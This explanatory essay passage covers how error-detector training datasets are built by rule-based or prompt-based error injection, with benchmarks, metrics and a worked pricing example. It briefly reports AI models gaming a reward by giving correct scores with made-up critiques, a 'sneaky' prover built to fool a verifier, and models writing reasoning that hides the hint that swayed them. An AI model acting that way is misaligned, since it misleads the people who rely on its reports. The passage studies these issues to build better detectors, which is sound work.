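# Static error datasets for training error detectors: how errors are injected by rule or by prompt, and what such datasets miss

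## What a static error dataset is, and the argument against it

An error detector is a model that judges whether a piece of work contains a mistake and, often, where the mistake is. The work may be a solution to a mathematics problem, a program, a paragraph of prose or a table of records. Developers use detectors to clean training data, to reward sound reasoning when training other models, and to check answers before anyone relies on them. Training a detector requires labeled examples of wrong work. Many developers get these from a static error dataset, a collection of errors that its builders finish before training starts and do not change as the detector improves.

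There are two easy ways to fill a static error dataset. In rule-based injection, builders use a program to alter correct work, for instance by changing a digit. In prompt-induced injection, they instruct a language model to write something wrong or give it misleading cues. Critics hold that both methods yield shallow, repetitive errors, and that a detector trained on them will miss the mistakes that matter. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for mathematical reasoning, in enough detail to analyze and test.

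For example, a shop sells 30 pencils at £0.20 each and 10 pens at £1.00 each. What is the average price per item sold? Here are a correct solution and two wrong ones.

| | Correct solution | The £0.45 solution | The £0.60 solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Pencils: 30 × £0.20 = £6 | Pencils: 30 × £0.20 = £8 | A pencil costs £0.20 and a pen £1.00 |
| Step 2 | Pens: 10 × £1.00 = £10 | Pens: 10 × £1.00 = £10 | £0.20 + £1.00 = £1.20 |
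| Step 3 | Average: (6 + 10)/40 = £0.40 | Average: (8 + 10)/40 = £0.45 | Average: £1.20/2 = £0.60 |

The £0.45 solution contains a calculation error, which anyone can find by redoing the multiplication, without reading the question. The calculations in the £0.60 solution are all correct, but the solver took the plain mean of two prices, as if the shop had sold equal numbers of pencils and pens. To notice this, a checker has to go back to the question and work out what the average is taken over.

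### What a detector takes in and puts out

The input is the problem and a proposed solution, usually split into steps, and often includes no reference answer or worked solution for comparison. The output varies much more.

*ScalePRM* (2025) trains detectors in three formats, each more detailed than the last. An outcome reward model returns a single "Yes" or "No" on the final answer. A process reward model, or PRM, returns "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and then an overall verdict. The third format adds a written rationale before each step's verdict. For the £0.60 solution, a good outcome model returns "No". A good PRM returns "correct", "correct", "incorrect" and then "No". A good PRM with rationales returns the same verdicts, but before rejecting step 3 it explains that the shop sold three times as many pencils as pens.

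Many PRMs return a number for each step instead of a word, so a rule is needed to locate the error from the numbers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error and counts a solution with no such step as correct. If a detector gives the three steps of the £0.45 solution scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the predicted error is at step 1, and the low score at step 3 doesn't change the prediction.

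*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for marking only the first error, which is that the status of every later step is debatable. Its benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems therefore requires the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. In the £0.45 solution, step 3 is a valid division of a wrong total, so one careful marker would pass it and another would fail it, but both would agree about step 1. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the detector returns a list of specific issues, and an empty list means that the proof is correct. The grading instructions don't count issues raised after the first fatal error as false, apparently for the same reason.

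Zheng and colleagues test two kinds of model on their benchmark: PRMs, which are trained on step labels, and critic models, which are general-purpose language models prompted to critique a solution step by step. A critique is the richest output a detector can give, but also the hardest to grade. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that picked out the same wrong step as the human annotators, but whose correction gave 22 handshakes when the true number was 12. That work therefore gives credit only when the critic also supplies a correction that leads to a valid solution.

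Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into a training version of the same trouble. Their detector reads a proof, summarises any issues, and assigns a score s′ of 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 1 (complete and rigorous). Mathematical experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' score. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0. A detector that also outputs 0 gets the full reward even if the issue it describes is nowhere in the proof. To close this gap the DeepSeek team trained another model to check whether the reported issues exist and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating of the detector's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores stayed as accurate as before. (The ratings came from the checking model that had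 also supplied the reward, so the rise is weaker evidence than it looks.)

### Why the labels are the hard part

Wrong solutions are easy to collect, but finding exactly where they go wrong is expensive for difficult problems. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, gave each solution to three of them, and added up to two more when the three disagreed. They discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of their material even though the annotators had reference solutions. The first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest subset.

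A solution can reach the right final answer through a faulty step, so checking only the answer misses some errors. The check works in the shop problem, where the faulty method gives £0.60 and the true average is £0.40. But if the shop had sold 20 pencils and 20 pens, the true average would have been £0.60, and the same method would have passed. Such cases are more common on harder problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, the *ProcessBench* annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% for GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% for MATH (competition problems), 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

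Another shortcut is to estimate the step labels automatically. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses a PRM trained on such pseudo-labels as one of its comparisons and reports that this PRM scores very low on *ProcessBench*.

This is where injection gets its appeal. A builder who starts from the correct solution and changes £6 to £8 in step 1 knows that there is an error, knows that it is in step 1, and knows what sort of error it is, all without paying a mathematician. (The position is only as reliable as the injection, of course. A language model told to spoil step 3 may spoil step 2 as well, or spoil nothing.)

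### Constructed or collected, fixed or adjusted

Zou and colleagues sort the ways of obtaining errors along two axes. The first is whether someone constructs the errors on purpose or collects errors that arose anyway. The second is whether the errors later change. Static errors stay fixed, while dynamic errors change through interaction, typically because a detector's successes and failures feed back into the model that produces the errors.

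Their examples of fixed and constructed errors include GrammarGPT, a project on Chinese grammar correction that induced ungrammatical sentences with contradictory cues such as "more than" next to "about". For fixed and collected errors, they cite FaithBench and HaluEval-Wild, which gather language models' hallucinations with the help of human annotators. For constructed and adjusted errors, they cite Prover–Verifier Games, in which a "sneaky" model writes plausible but flawed solutions to fool a verifier. Their own system also belongs in this group. They give no clear example of collected and adjusted errors, but the loop in *DeepSeekMath-V2* seems to fit. The proof-writing model trains against the detector, its unintended errors become harder to spot, and the hard ones go back into the detector's training data.

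| | Fixed once made | Adjusted through interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed on purpose | GrammarGPT; the faulty questions in *MathClean* | Prover–Verifier Games; the system of Zou and colleagues |
| Collected from honest attempts | FaithBench; HaluEval-Wild; *ProcessBench*; the faulty answers in *MathClean* | The training loop of *DeepSeekMath-V2* |

*MathClean* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2025), which appears twice in the table, contains both injected errors and errors that models made while solving problems. Zou and colleagues use it as their leading example of injection and say its builders injected logical, expression and calculation errors. But Liang and colleagues injected errors only into the *questions*, by giving a language model ten prompts for ten kinds of fault, such as a missing condition or two conditions that contradict each other. The logic and computing errors are in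 the *answers*. Four models of very different strength tried to solve the problems, and graduate students labelled their answers. Of the 610 wrong answers, 52% had logic errors, 38% computing errors and 10% expression errors, and Liang and colleagues say that these shares closely follow how often the models make each kind of mistake.

So a dataset can be static without being artificial. Zou and colleagues criticize static errors in general, but their reasons are that rules produce a limited range of errors and that the same cues repeat. These mostly apply to errors that are both constructed and fixed (the top left cell of the table), so the argument should be strongest there.

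### Precision, recall and base rate

People who build detectors use several measures to judge whether one "fails", and these are easy to confuse. An item is positive if it contains an error. *Recall* is the share of positive items that the detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are positive. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are positive, so it depends on the material and not on the detector.

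Precision depends on the base rate, often dramatically. Take a detector with a recall of 90% that also flags 10% of correct solutions, and give it 1,000 solutions. If half of them contain an error, it flags 450 faulty ones and 50 sound ones, which makes a precision of 90%. If only 5% contain an error, it flags 45 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, and precision falls to 32%. The detector is exactly the same in both cases. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b:

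precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The builders of a test set largely choose its base rate, the share of items that contain an error. Zheng and colleagues balanced their sample between right and wrong final answers, and annotation found errors in 2,221 of the 3,400 solutions, or 65%. In the answer half of *MathClean*, the share is 30.5%. Builders who inject errors can set any rate. In neither case can a user learn from the base rate how often the detector will be right about their own material.

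Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even for a program that detects no errors, if most of the answers are correct. Of the 800 easier answers in *MathClean*, 637 are correct, so a program that approves every answer is 79.6% accurate. On those answers, Liang and colleagues measured 75.4% for OpenAI's o1-preview, which is worse than approving everything, and 80.8% for GPT-4o, which is only slightly better.

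*ProcessBench* avoids this by computing accuracy separately on faulty and sound solutions, then taking the harmonic mean of the two accuracies x and y, 2xy/(x + y). A detector that approves everything scores 0 on the faulty solutions and so 0 overall. Zheng and colleagues call the result F1, which may confuse readers because F1 ordinarily means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The two measures can differ widely for the same detector, and the *ProcessBench* F1 also requires the detector to identify the right step, not just give the right verdict.

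### The argument in numbered form

The case that Zou and colleagues make against static errors takes up a single paragraph of their related-work section. Spelled out, with one premise that they leave implicit, it runs like this:

1. **Injected errors come from few patterns.** A rule produces only the errors that its author thought of, and a prompt produces variations on its cue. Zou and colleagues say that the limits of rule design leave such datasets with less diversity. A rule that alters products will give thousands of versions of the £0.45 solution and never the £0.60 one.

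2. **Injected errors carry surface marks.** The phrase Zou and colleagues use is "patterned and superficial", and they add that such errors are less stealthy, meaning easier for a detector to catch. The mark might be a product that doesn't multiply out, or a change in wording at the spot where somebody made the edit.

3. **Detectors learn the patterns and the marks.** Training favours whatever separates wrong samples from right ones. If redoing the multiplications is enough for that, nothing pushes the detector to learn what an average is. Zou and colleagues suspect that high scores on static benchmarks may come from memorisation or pattern matching.

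4. **Real errors lack those patterns and marks.** This is the implicit premise, and the argument needs it. If students and models made honest mistakes that looked just like the injected ones, a detector that had learned the patterns would do fine.

5. **A fixed set cannot follow errors that adapt.** The models that produce the work improve, or train against the detector, and their mistakes change. The dataset does not.

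The conclusion is that detectors trained on such datasets fail on deeper faults, like the one in the £0.60 solution, and on faults that adapt. Zou and colleagues are more cautious, writing that models trained on static errors "may fail to learn robust recognition strategies".

Premises 1 to 4 support the first half of the conclusion, failure on deeper faults. Premise 5 alone supports the second half, failure on adaptive faults, because even a rich and natural dataset is fixed once it is made. Errors that do adapt can still be formulaic. Zou and colleagues complain that those from Prover–Verifier Games often follow templates, such as an altered conclusion or a reversed cause and effect.

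Parts of the argument predate language-model detectors or appear in other fields. *D2A* (2021), a dataset for finding security flaws in software, criticizes earlier synthetic datasets for being generated from predefined patterns, which cannot represent how real programs behave. This objection is close to premises 1 and 4 combined. *Tricky²* (2026), which uses language models to inject bugs into programs, lists as a limitation that the injected patterns depend on the two models used and may change as those models evolve. That concern is about reproducing the dataset later rather than about detectors, but it shows how much a prompt-made dataset depends on the models as they were when it was made.

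As evidence that detectors fail in this way, Zou and colleagues give one example, *Putnam-AXIOM*, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems that includes altered versions of some of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in that evaluation, scored 41.9% on the originals, and its accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points on the paired variations. *Putnam-AXIOM* interprets this drop as a sign of memorisation. But the models were solving problems, not looking for errors in someone else's solution, and they had not been trained on injected errors to do so. The example makes premise 3 plausible by analogy, but direct evidence about detectors has to come from other experiments.

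## Injecting errors by rule

The full procedure for rule-based injection has seven steps:

1. Take work that a person or a program has verified.
2. Choose a position, such as step 1 of a solution.
3. Choose an operator (a type of change) that fits this position.
4. Apply the operator.
5. Recompute the later steps from the wrong result, or leave them alone.
6. Check that the outcome really is wrong.
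7. Store the position and type of the error as its label.

A program could produce the £0.45 solution to the shop problem by choosing step 1, changing its result from £6 to £8, and recomputing the average from £8.

Verified solutions are easiest to get when the same program writes the problem and solves it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) fill numbers into twelve problem templates and compute every intermediate value exactly. One random seed determines the whole dataset of 500 correct and 900 faulty solutions, without any annotators or language models.

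Natural language offers no such certainty. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic Rules-Based Corpus Generation for Native Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, started from large public collections of Chinese text and had annotators judge a random sample of 1,000 sentences. A little over 97% were grammatical, so a few percent of the supposedly correct sentences probably had errors of their own. (A later filter, which dropped the tenth of the sentences that looked least probable to a language model, may have removed some of these.)

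An operator can be applied only where there is something for it to change. A percentage mix-up, for example, requires a percentage. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) put carry errors into long multiplications only at columns that add up to 9 or 10, where being off by one changes the carry.

The check in step 6 matters because operators can misfire. One of the operators that Goel and colleagues use replaces a percentage p with 100 − p, which changes nothing when p is 50. Swapping × for + does nothing to 2 × 2. A program that doesn't check for such cases will label some correct solutions as wrong.

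### Operators in four fields

The table below gives operators for arithmetic (from Goel and colleagues), algebra, logic and grammar (from Ma and colleagues). The algebra operators are from *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu et al., 2026), whose software implements a taxonomy of "mal-rules", the faulty procedures behind students' mistakes. The logic operators are from *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026). The examples are only illustrations, and the grammar ones are in English, though the original operators work on Chinese.

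| Field | Operator | Correct | After injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add 1 to the result | 30 × £0.20 = £6 | 30 × £0.20 = £7 |
| Arithmetic | Multiply the result by 10 | 30 × £0.20 = £6 | 30 × £0.20 = £60 |
| Arithmetic | Use the wrong operation | 30 × £0.20 = £6 | 30 + £0.20 = £30.20 |
| Arithmetic | Confuse what is kept with what is removed | 20% off, so pay 80% | 20% off, so pay 20% |
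| Algebra | Multiply only the first term in a bracket | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 15 | 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 5 |
| Algebra | Mishandle a minus sign | −2(3x − 4) = −6x + 8 | −2(3x − 4) = −6x − 8 |
| Algebra | Divide only one side | 4x = 12, so x = 3 | 4x = 12, so x = 12 |
| Logic | Read "exactly one" as "both or neither" | Exactly one of A and B is true. A is false, so B is true. | Exactly one of A and B is true. A is false, so B is false. |
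| Logic | Reverse an implication | If A, then B. A is true, so B is true. | If A, then B. B is true, so A is true. |
| Grammar | Insert a synonym | We must leave. | We must have to leave. |
| Grammar | Break a fixed pairing of words | She made a mistake. | She did a mistake. |
| Grammar | Reverse the order of two parts | a red door | a door red |

Zou and colleagues call static errors superficial, which is fair for adding 1 to a result but less so for the algebra rows. Someone who writes 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 5 has misunderstood what a bracket means, and may calculate perfectly from then on. A rule can even produce the £0.60 solution by averaging the unit prices and ignoring the quantities. But somebody has to think of that rule first, and the program needs the solution in a form that shows which numbers are prices and which are quantities.

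*MalruleLib* (2026) turns such misconceptions into programs. For each problem, the software writes out the correct working and the working of a student who has the misconception. The numbers in each template can vary, so it can generate millions of these pairs. *MalruleLib* also tests nine language models on predicting what such a student would do. Their accuracy drops by 10 to 21 percentage points when the new problem comes from a different template. This suggests that one misconception can look quite different from one template to the next, although the test measures prediction of a student's work rather than error detection. Counting rules therefore understates the variety in a dataset where each rule covers several templates.

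### An earlier example: Chinese grammar

Ma and colleagues divided native speakers' grammar errors into six categories, following linguistics textbooks, and wrote more detailed rules under each. Besides the three kinds of error in the table, their program removes part of a sentence, fuses two sentence patterns into one, or introduces a logical error. It first splits the sentence into words and tags their parts of speech to determine which words to move or remove. This produced a training set of about 591,000 sentence pairs.

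Ma and colleagues tested it on 6,767 faulty sentences from school examinations, civil-service examinations and news sites. They count these as real errors by native speakers, though examiners may have written some on purpose. The table shows how one correction model did on this test after training on different data. The score is F0.5, which combines precision and recall like F1 but gives precision more weight. The model has to make the right correction, not just detect the error.

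| Training data | Sentences | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random insertions, deletions and replacements of words | 1,000,000 | 3.4 |
| Real errors by foreign learners of Chinese | 1,220,000 | 14.9 |
| Errors injected by linguistic rules | 591,000 | 19.0 |
| Learners' errors and rule-made errors together | 1,811,000 | 22.1 |

Twice as many real errors gave a worse result than the artificial ones. The real errors came from learners, while Ma and colleagues wrote their rules with native speakers in mind. This result complicates the argument against static datasets, which assumes that real errors lack the patterns of injected ones. How well the training errors match the errors in use seems to matter more here than whether they are real or artificial.

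On a benchmark of learners' errors, the linguistic rules lost most of their advantage over random edits. Ma and colleagues trained a model first on artificial errors and then on real learners' errors. The model scored 26.1 without the artificial errors, 30.4 with rule-made errors, and 30.2 with a million random edits. The rules needed fewer sentences to reach about the same score, but 1.6 million random edits raised the score to 31.8.

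The injected errors are also smaller than the native speakers' errors. Correcting a sentence with injected errors takes 2.2 character edits on average, compared with 4.2 for a sentence in the native speakers' test set.

### Leaving the later steps alone, or recomputing them

If a program changes £6 to £8 in step 1 of the shop solution, it can leave the later steps unchanged or recalculate them from £8.

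| | Later steps left alone | Later steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Pencils: 30 × £0.20 = £8 | Pencils: 30 × £0.20 = £8 |
| Step 2 | Pens: 10 × £1.00 = £10 | Pens: 10 × £1.00 = £10 |
| Step 3 | Average: (6 + 10)/40 = £0.40 | Average: (8 + 10)/40 = £0.45 |

In the left column, the pencils bring in £8 in step 1 and £6 in step 3. A detector can detect the mismatch by comparing the two numbers, without multiplying anything. The final answer is still correct, so a check of the answer alone would pass the solution. Step 3 also no longer follows from the steps before it, so the program has created a second error without recording it.

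In the right column, the only false statement about the pencils is the multiplication, and the wrong value leads to a wrong answer. Real mistakes usually carry forward in this way, because a student who has written £8 will use that value in the steps that follow.

To recompute, the program needs a record of which later numbers depend on the one it changed. Goel and colleagues' templates define every step, which lets their program rewrite all the later steps from the wrong value. In a solution written in free prose, a later "6" might be the pencil money or the number of boxes on a shelf. This is one reason to inject errors into templates or symbols rather than text.

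Recomputing the later steps also leaves open how to label them, the problem that led Zheng and colleagues to mark only the first error in *ProcessBench*. Chi and Wang count every step after the first error as wrong, including steps like step 3 in the right column, because the starting point is invalid. Goel and colleagues record separately that the later steps carry an earlier error forward, so users of the data can decide whether to count those steps as wrong.

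### Injection with a symbolic prover

Chi and Wang aim to make wrong solutions to logic puzzles, with the location of the first error known for certain. Each puzzle has statements that are true or false and rules that connect them, such as "exactly one of A and B is true". They use a symbolic prover, a program that decides whether a statement follows logically from others.

Chi and Wang's pipeline first builds a correct solution by working backwards from the conclusion through a pool of rule templates until it reaches given facts, while a prover checks that every step follows. The pipeline then picks a step to corrupt and chooses an error that suits the rule used there, which Chi and Wang call template-aware injection. For example, it misreads "exactly one" as "both or neither" only in a step that uses an "exactly one" rule. The pipeline adds the chosen step's corrupted conclusion to the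 known facts, and the prover recomputes all the later steps.

The prover also tests whether the corrupted conclusion follows from the given facts and the earlier steps. If it does, the step is valid and the program discards the sample. This check corresponds to step 6 of the procedure at the start of this section, but it is stricter than comparing the new value with the old one, because a conclusion can differ from the original and still be justified.

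The test doesn't work for what Chi and Wang call structural errors, because the conclusion may be true even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. They inject four kinds: reversing an implication, using a fact before establishing it, arguing in a circle, and repeating an earlier step. For these, the program checks the direction and order of the reasoning instead.

One of their samples is about a baker called Monkey Buns. Under one rule in the problem, he is cheerful if exactly one of two statements is true: baking brings him joy, or he makes animal-shaped pastries. He is gloomy, so the statements are either both true or both false. The correct solution establishes that he makes the pastries and then concludes that baking brings him joy. The faulty solution skips the step about the pastries but reaches the same conclusion, so checking only the answer would miss the error.

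The labels record exactly what the program changed, but a human marker might not agree that every change is an error. The missing fact about the pastries follows from what the solution has already established, so a lenient marker might say that the solver skipped a line. Repeating a valid step is clumsy, but it adds nothing false. Missing facts and repeated steps together make up about 10% of the 20,000 training samples.

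In the last stage, a language model turns the symbols into prose. It writes a short background story, one sentence stating that each fact is true and another stating that it is false, and then the solution steps. The correct and faulty solutions share the story and these sentences, so that they differ only in their reasoning. The prompt also forbids words that would reveal the label, such as "mistake", "unsupported" and "assumes". However, the prover checks only the symbols, so a bad translation can make a correct label wrong. The prompt also identifies the faulty steps and includes special instructions for rewording them, so they could still sound different from the correct ones.

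### What the prover-made errors taught

Chi and Wang trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, as PRMs on this data. Each model receives the goal, the initial information, the previous steps and the current step, and outputs "true" or "false".

The main test is Best-of-8. An untrained copy of the model writes eight solutions to a question. The PRM scores every step, gives each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, and picks the solution with the highest score. The eight solutions are the same whichever method chooses among them, so a better result comes from better choosing. The figures are average scores over seven logic benchmarks.

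| How the solution is chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the untrained model | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Most common answer among the eight | 0.574 or 0.609 | 0.540 |
| Scores from the best comparison model | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Scores from the PRM trained on injected errors | 0.591 | 0.615 |

The PRMs clearly improve on the untrained models, but their lead over the best comparison models, which had different training data, is small, especially for Qwen.

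It is unclear whether the PRM beats a simple majority vote for Llama. Chi and Wang report an average of 0.574 for the vote, but the seven individual scores they give for it average 0.609, which is higher than the PRM's 0.591. At least one of the reported figures must be wrong, because on one benchmark the vote scores higher (0.720) than the share of questions for which *any* of the eight solutions was correct (0.604).

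*ProcessBench* is a harder test, with errors that models made while solving math problems. The Llama model's average F1 there is 4.1 before training on injected samples, 10.0 after training on 5,000 of them, and 19.2 after training on 20,000. On OlympiadBench, F1 fell from 5.3 to 4.1 with the smaller training set but reached 18.6 with the larger one. So some of what the model learned from artificial logic errors carries over to real mathematical ones, and more data helped. But 19.2 is very low. A detector that approved every correct solution could reach it by locating fewer than 11% of the errors.

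Chi and Wang also tested existing models on 100 solutions from their data, each seven to ten steps long. The first column shows how often each model found the first error, and the second shows how often it judged a single step correctly.

| Model | First error found | Steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 86.6% |
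| Gemini 3.1 | 82.5% | 94.1% |

Some gap between the columns is inevitable, because a model that finds the first error must also approve every step before it, and small mistakes add up. A model that judged each step independently with 94.1% accuracy would get eight steps in a row right only 61% of the time. Gemini 3.1 scored well above 61%. Chi and Wang nevertheless take the gap as confirmation that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification. The wide range of scores is more informative than the gap, because it shows that prover-made errors were hard for some strong models and fairly easy for the best one.

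Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates restrict the diversity of the errors, which may not cover the mistakes that language models make in open-ended reasoning, and that the method suits fields where the reasoning has an explicit logical form. Zou and colleagues make a similar criticism. The training set shows this limited diversity, as 54% of the samples involve confusing "and", "or" and "exactly one" in some way. None of the eleven error types would turn the correct shop solution into the £0.60 one.

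### MathDebugger, the latest version of MathClean

*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) is the latest version of *MathClean* under a new name. The errors in its questions still come from prompts, and those in its answers from honest attempts, not from rules. Human annotators solved every item and assigned the labels, so the labels don't depend on the prompts.

The dataset has 2,000 correct questions, 2,000 faulty questions and 2,000 answers. The faulty questions come in four types with 500 examples each. In the shop problem, the four types might look like this:

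- *Expression error*: the question asks for "its average price" without making clear what "its" refers to.
- *Lack of conditions*: the question leaves out how many pens the shop sold.
- *Contradiction*: the question adds that the shop sold 50 items in total.
- *Unrealistic*: the shop sells two and a half pens.

Annotators classify an answer by its earliest error. Setting up the wrong equation is a logic error, and making an arithmetic mistake after setting up the right one is a computing error. The £0.60 solution would count as a logic error and the £0.45 solution as a computing error. An answer has an expression error if its reasoning is sound but the answer is incomplete or badly written.

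Liang and colleagues tested 14 language models, the newest from 2025. On questions, the best accuracy was about 76% for both the easier and the harder half, compared with 50% for guessing. On the easier answers, the best model reached 82.4%, hardly more than the 79.6% from approving every answer. On the harder answers, the best result was 78.6%, compared with 63% from approving every answer. The models also had difficulty naming the type of error in a wrong answer. The best was right about 64% of the time, while always guessing "logic error" would be right 52% of the time.

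Liang and colleagues treat "no error" as the positive class when calculating the F1 scores in their main results. A program that approves all the easier answers would get an F1 of 88.7, and only two of the 14 language models beat that. In an appendix, they report F1 both ways for a set of representative runs on answers. It is 86.3 when the positive class is "no error" and 43.1 when it is "error", which is the relevant figure for finding errors.

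Liang and colleagues also tested three process reward models (PRMs) on the answers. On the easier half, all three were less accurate than simply approving every answer. However, they were given each answer as one long step, and PRMs are designed to score steps separately.

In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026) criticize *MathClean* because its questions are not challenging enough and it lacks stepwise labels. Five of them also worked on *MathDebugger*, so this is partly self-criticism. It is also partly a case for their own benchmark, which uses harder problems and records which of five checks a faulty question fails. The complaint about labels is fair, but the one about difficulty is less convincing, because harder mathematics doesn't necessarily make a fault harder to spot. In the *MathDebugger* results, o1 is slightly more accurate at spotting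 faulty questions in the harder half (76.4%) than in the easier half (73.2%).

### What rules do well

Injecting errors by rule saves much of the work of labeling them by hand. Labeling the 6,000 items in *MathDebugger* took 30 annotators and 10 reviewers two months and cost about $50,000, or roughly $8 per item. Even then, the annotators' agreement on contradictions in harder questions was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An injection program produces exactly the same labels when rerun with the same random seed, and once the rules exist, another thousand samples cost almost nothing.

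Rules also let builders control the type and position of errors. Builders can make as many errors of a rare type as they like, put them early or late in a solution, and pair each faulty solution with a correct one that is otherwise the same. Type labels can also help a model repair faults. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o what kind of fault a question had, it repaired 53.9% of the questions with missing conditions, compared with 49.2% without that information.

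This control allows some experiments that would be difficult with collected errors. Goel and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to recognise when the model is working from a corrupted earlier step. They trained it on four of their five error types and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each type held out in turn, for five model setups. In every case, the probe ranked a random faulty sample above a random correct one more than 91% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

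That is weak evidence that a detector trained on injected errors learns more than the particular patterns it has seen. All five operators change a value in the same kind of templated arithmetic problem, and Goel and colleagues point out that the faulty and correct versions still differ in surface cues such as digits, units and length. A probe trained on "add 1" errors that also detects "multiply by 10" errors may still miss the error in the £0.60 solution, where every calculation is correct.

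## Inducing errors by prompt

A language model can write the £0.60 solution without anyone programming a rule for it. The dataset builder describes the error in a prompt, and the model supplies the wording, the numbers and the later steps. However, the builder can't be certain that the model followed the prompt.

Writers often don't distinguish between three methods of inducing errors by prompt. In *direct instruction*, the prompt names a type of error and the model writes an error of that type into a correct solution. With *cue words*, the prompt lists words that clash, and the model builds text around them. With a *misleading context*, the prompt contains a false hint or premise, and the model makes an error while trying to answer correctly. The prompts below are illustrations.

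| Method | Prompt for the shop problem | What the builder controls | How to check the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | "Here is a correct solution. Rewrite step 3 so that it averages the two prices and ignores the quantities. Don't mention the change." | The type and position of the error | Compare the new text with the old, and confirm that step 3 is wrong and the other steps are unchanged |
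| Cue words | "Write a sentence about the shop's sales with both 'more than' and 'about' before the same number." | The clashing words | Search for the words, and confirm that they clash in this sentence |
| Misleading context | "My teacher got £0.60. Solve the problem step by step." | At most, the wrong answer | Compare the answer with £0.40, then read the solution to find the first wrong step |

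Requiring cue words works better for grammatical errors than for mathematical ones. The wording alone makes "The shop sold more than about 40 items" faulty. But if a builder requires a solution to the shop problem to contain the words "divide by 2", the model might make the intended error, £1.20/2 = £0.60. It might also make a different error, £16/2 = £8, or simplify 16/40 to 8/20 and reach the correct answer, £0.40.

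A misleading context gives the builder the least control, but its errors are closest to natural ones, because the model isn't told to make them. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points when a user's message suggested a wrong answer, and that the models wrote plausible reasoning for the wrong answer that almost never mentioned the suggestion. A context can also cause errors without containing a falsehood. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CAP-CoT*, cite findings that irrelevant information lowers accuracy in arithmetic and that reordering the premises of a problem can cause large drops.

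The builder has to remove the hint before storing the sample. If the hint "assume that the average price is the mean of the two prices" stays in the problem, the £0.60 solution follows correctly from the problem as stated. The error is then in the question, as in the faulty questions of *MathClean*, and a detector that approves the solution is correct.

### Cue words in GrammarGPT

The best-known use of cue words is in Chinese grammar correction. For *GrammarGPT*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) wanted training examples of six types of error that native speakers make. Three of the types come with cue words. For these, they collected clashing pairs of cue words from public websites and told ChatGPT to write ungrammatical sentences with them. For the other three, they collected faulty sentences from websites and had people correct them.

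| Type | Example or description | Source | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant component | "more than about one million" | ChatGPT | 23.5% |
| Structural confusion | "The cause of the failure is caused by the server" | ChatGPT | 28.3% |
| Improper collocation | "promoting the pace" instead of "accelerating the pace" | ChatGPT | 13.7% |
| Improper word order | A phrase in the wrong place | People | 6.5% |
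| Improper logic | "apologizes to people from all walks of life and villagers" | People | 13.2% |
| Missing component | A verb without the noun it needs | People | 15.1% |

The villagers sentence shows why cues can't cover every error. "People from all walks of life" already includes villagers, but the sentence lists the two as separate groups. Neither phrase is wrong, and the two don't generally conflict. The error depends on what the words mean, so a list of word pairs can't capture it. The £0.60 solution is similar, since adding two prices and halving the sum is fine in some problems but wrong in this one.

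Cues also make the errors easy to find. Fan and colleagues point out that anyone who recognizes the clashing words can detect and correct these errors, which is why they could reverse the process to generate them. So the errors that are easiest to produce from cues are also the ones a detector can catch by looking for a few fixed phrases.

The complete dataset had only 1,061 sentence pairs. The table shows how well a 7-billion-parameter language model corrected 500 test sentences after training on different parts of the dataset. "Names swapped" means Fan and colleagues replaced names of people and places with similar ones, so that the model would attend to the grammar.

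| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's part only | 13.9 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| ChatGPT's part only | 30.9 | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT's part only, names swapped | 44.9 | 6.5 | 20.6 |
| Both parts, names swapped | 46.9 | 18.6 | 35.8 |

Used alone, ChatGPT's sentences gave better results than the human-annotated ones. But there were nearly twice as many of them, and Fan and colleagues add that errors without cues are harder to correct. The last two rows show that adding the errors that cues couldn't produce nearly tripled recall without lowering precision. Some of this gain may come from having 50% more data, but we can't tell how much without results for each type of error.

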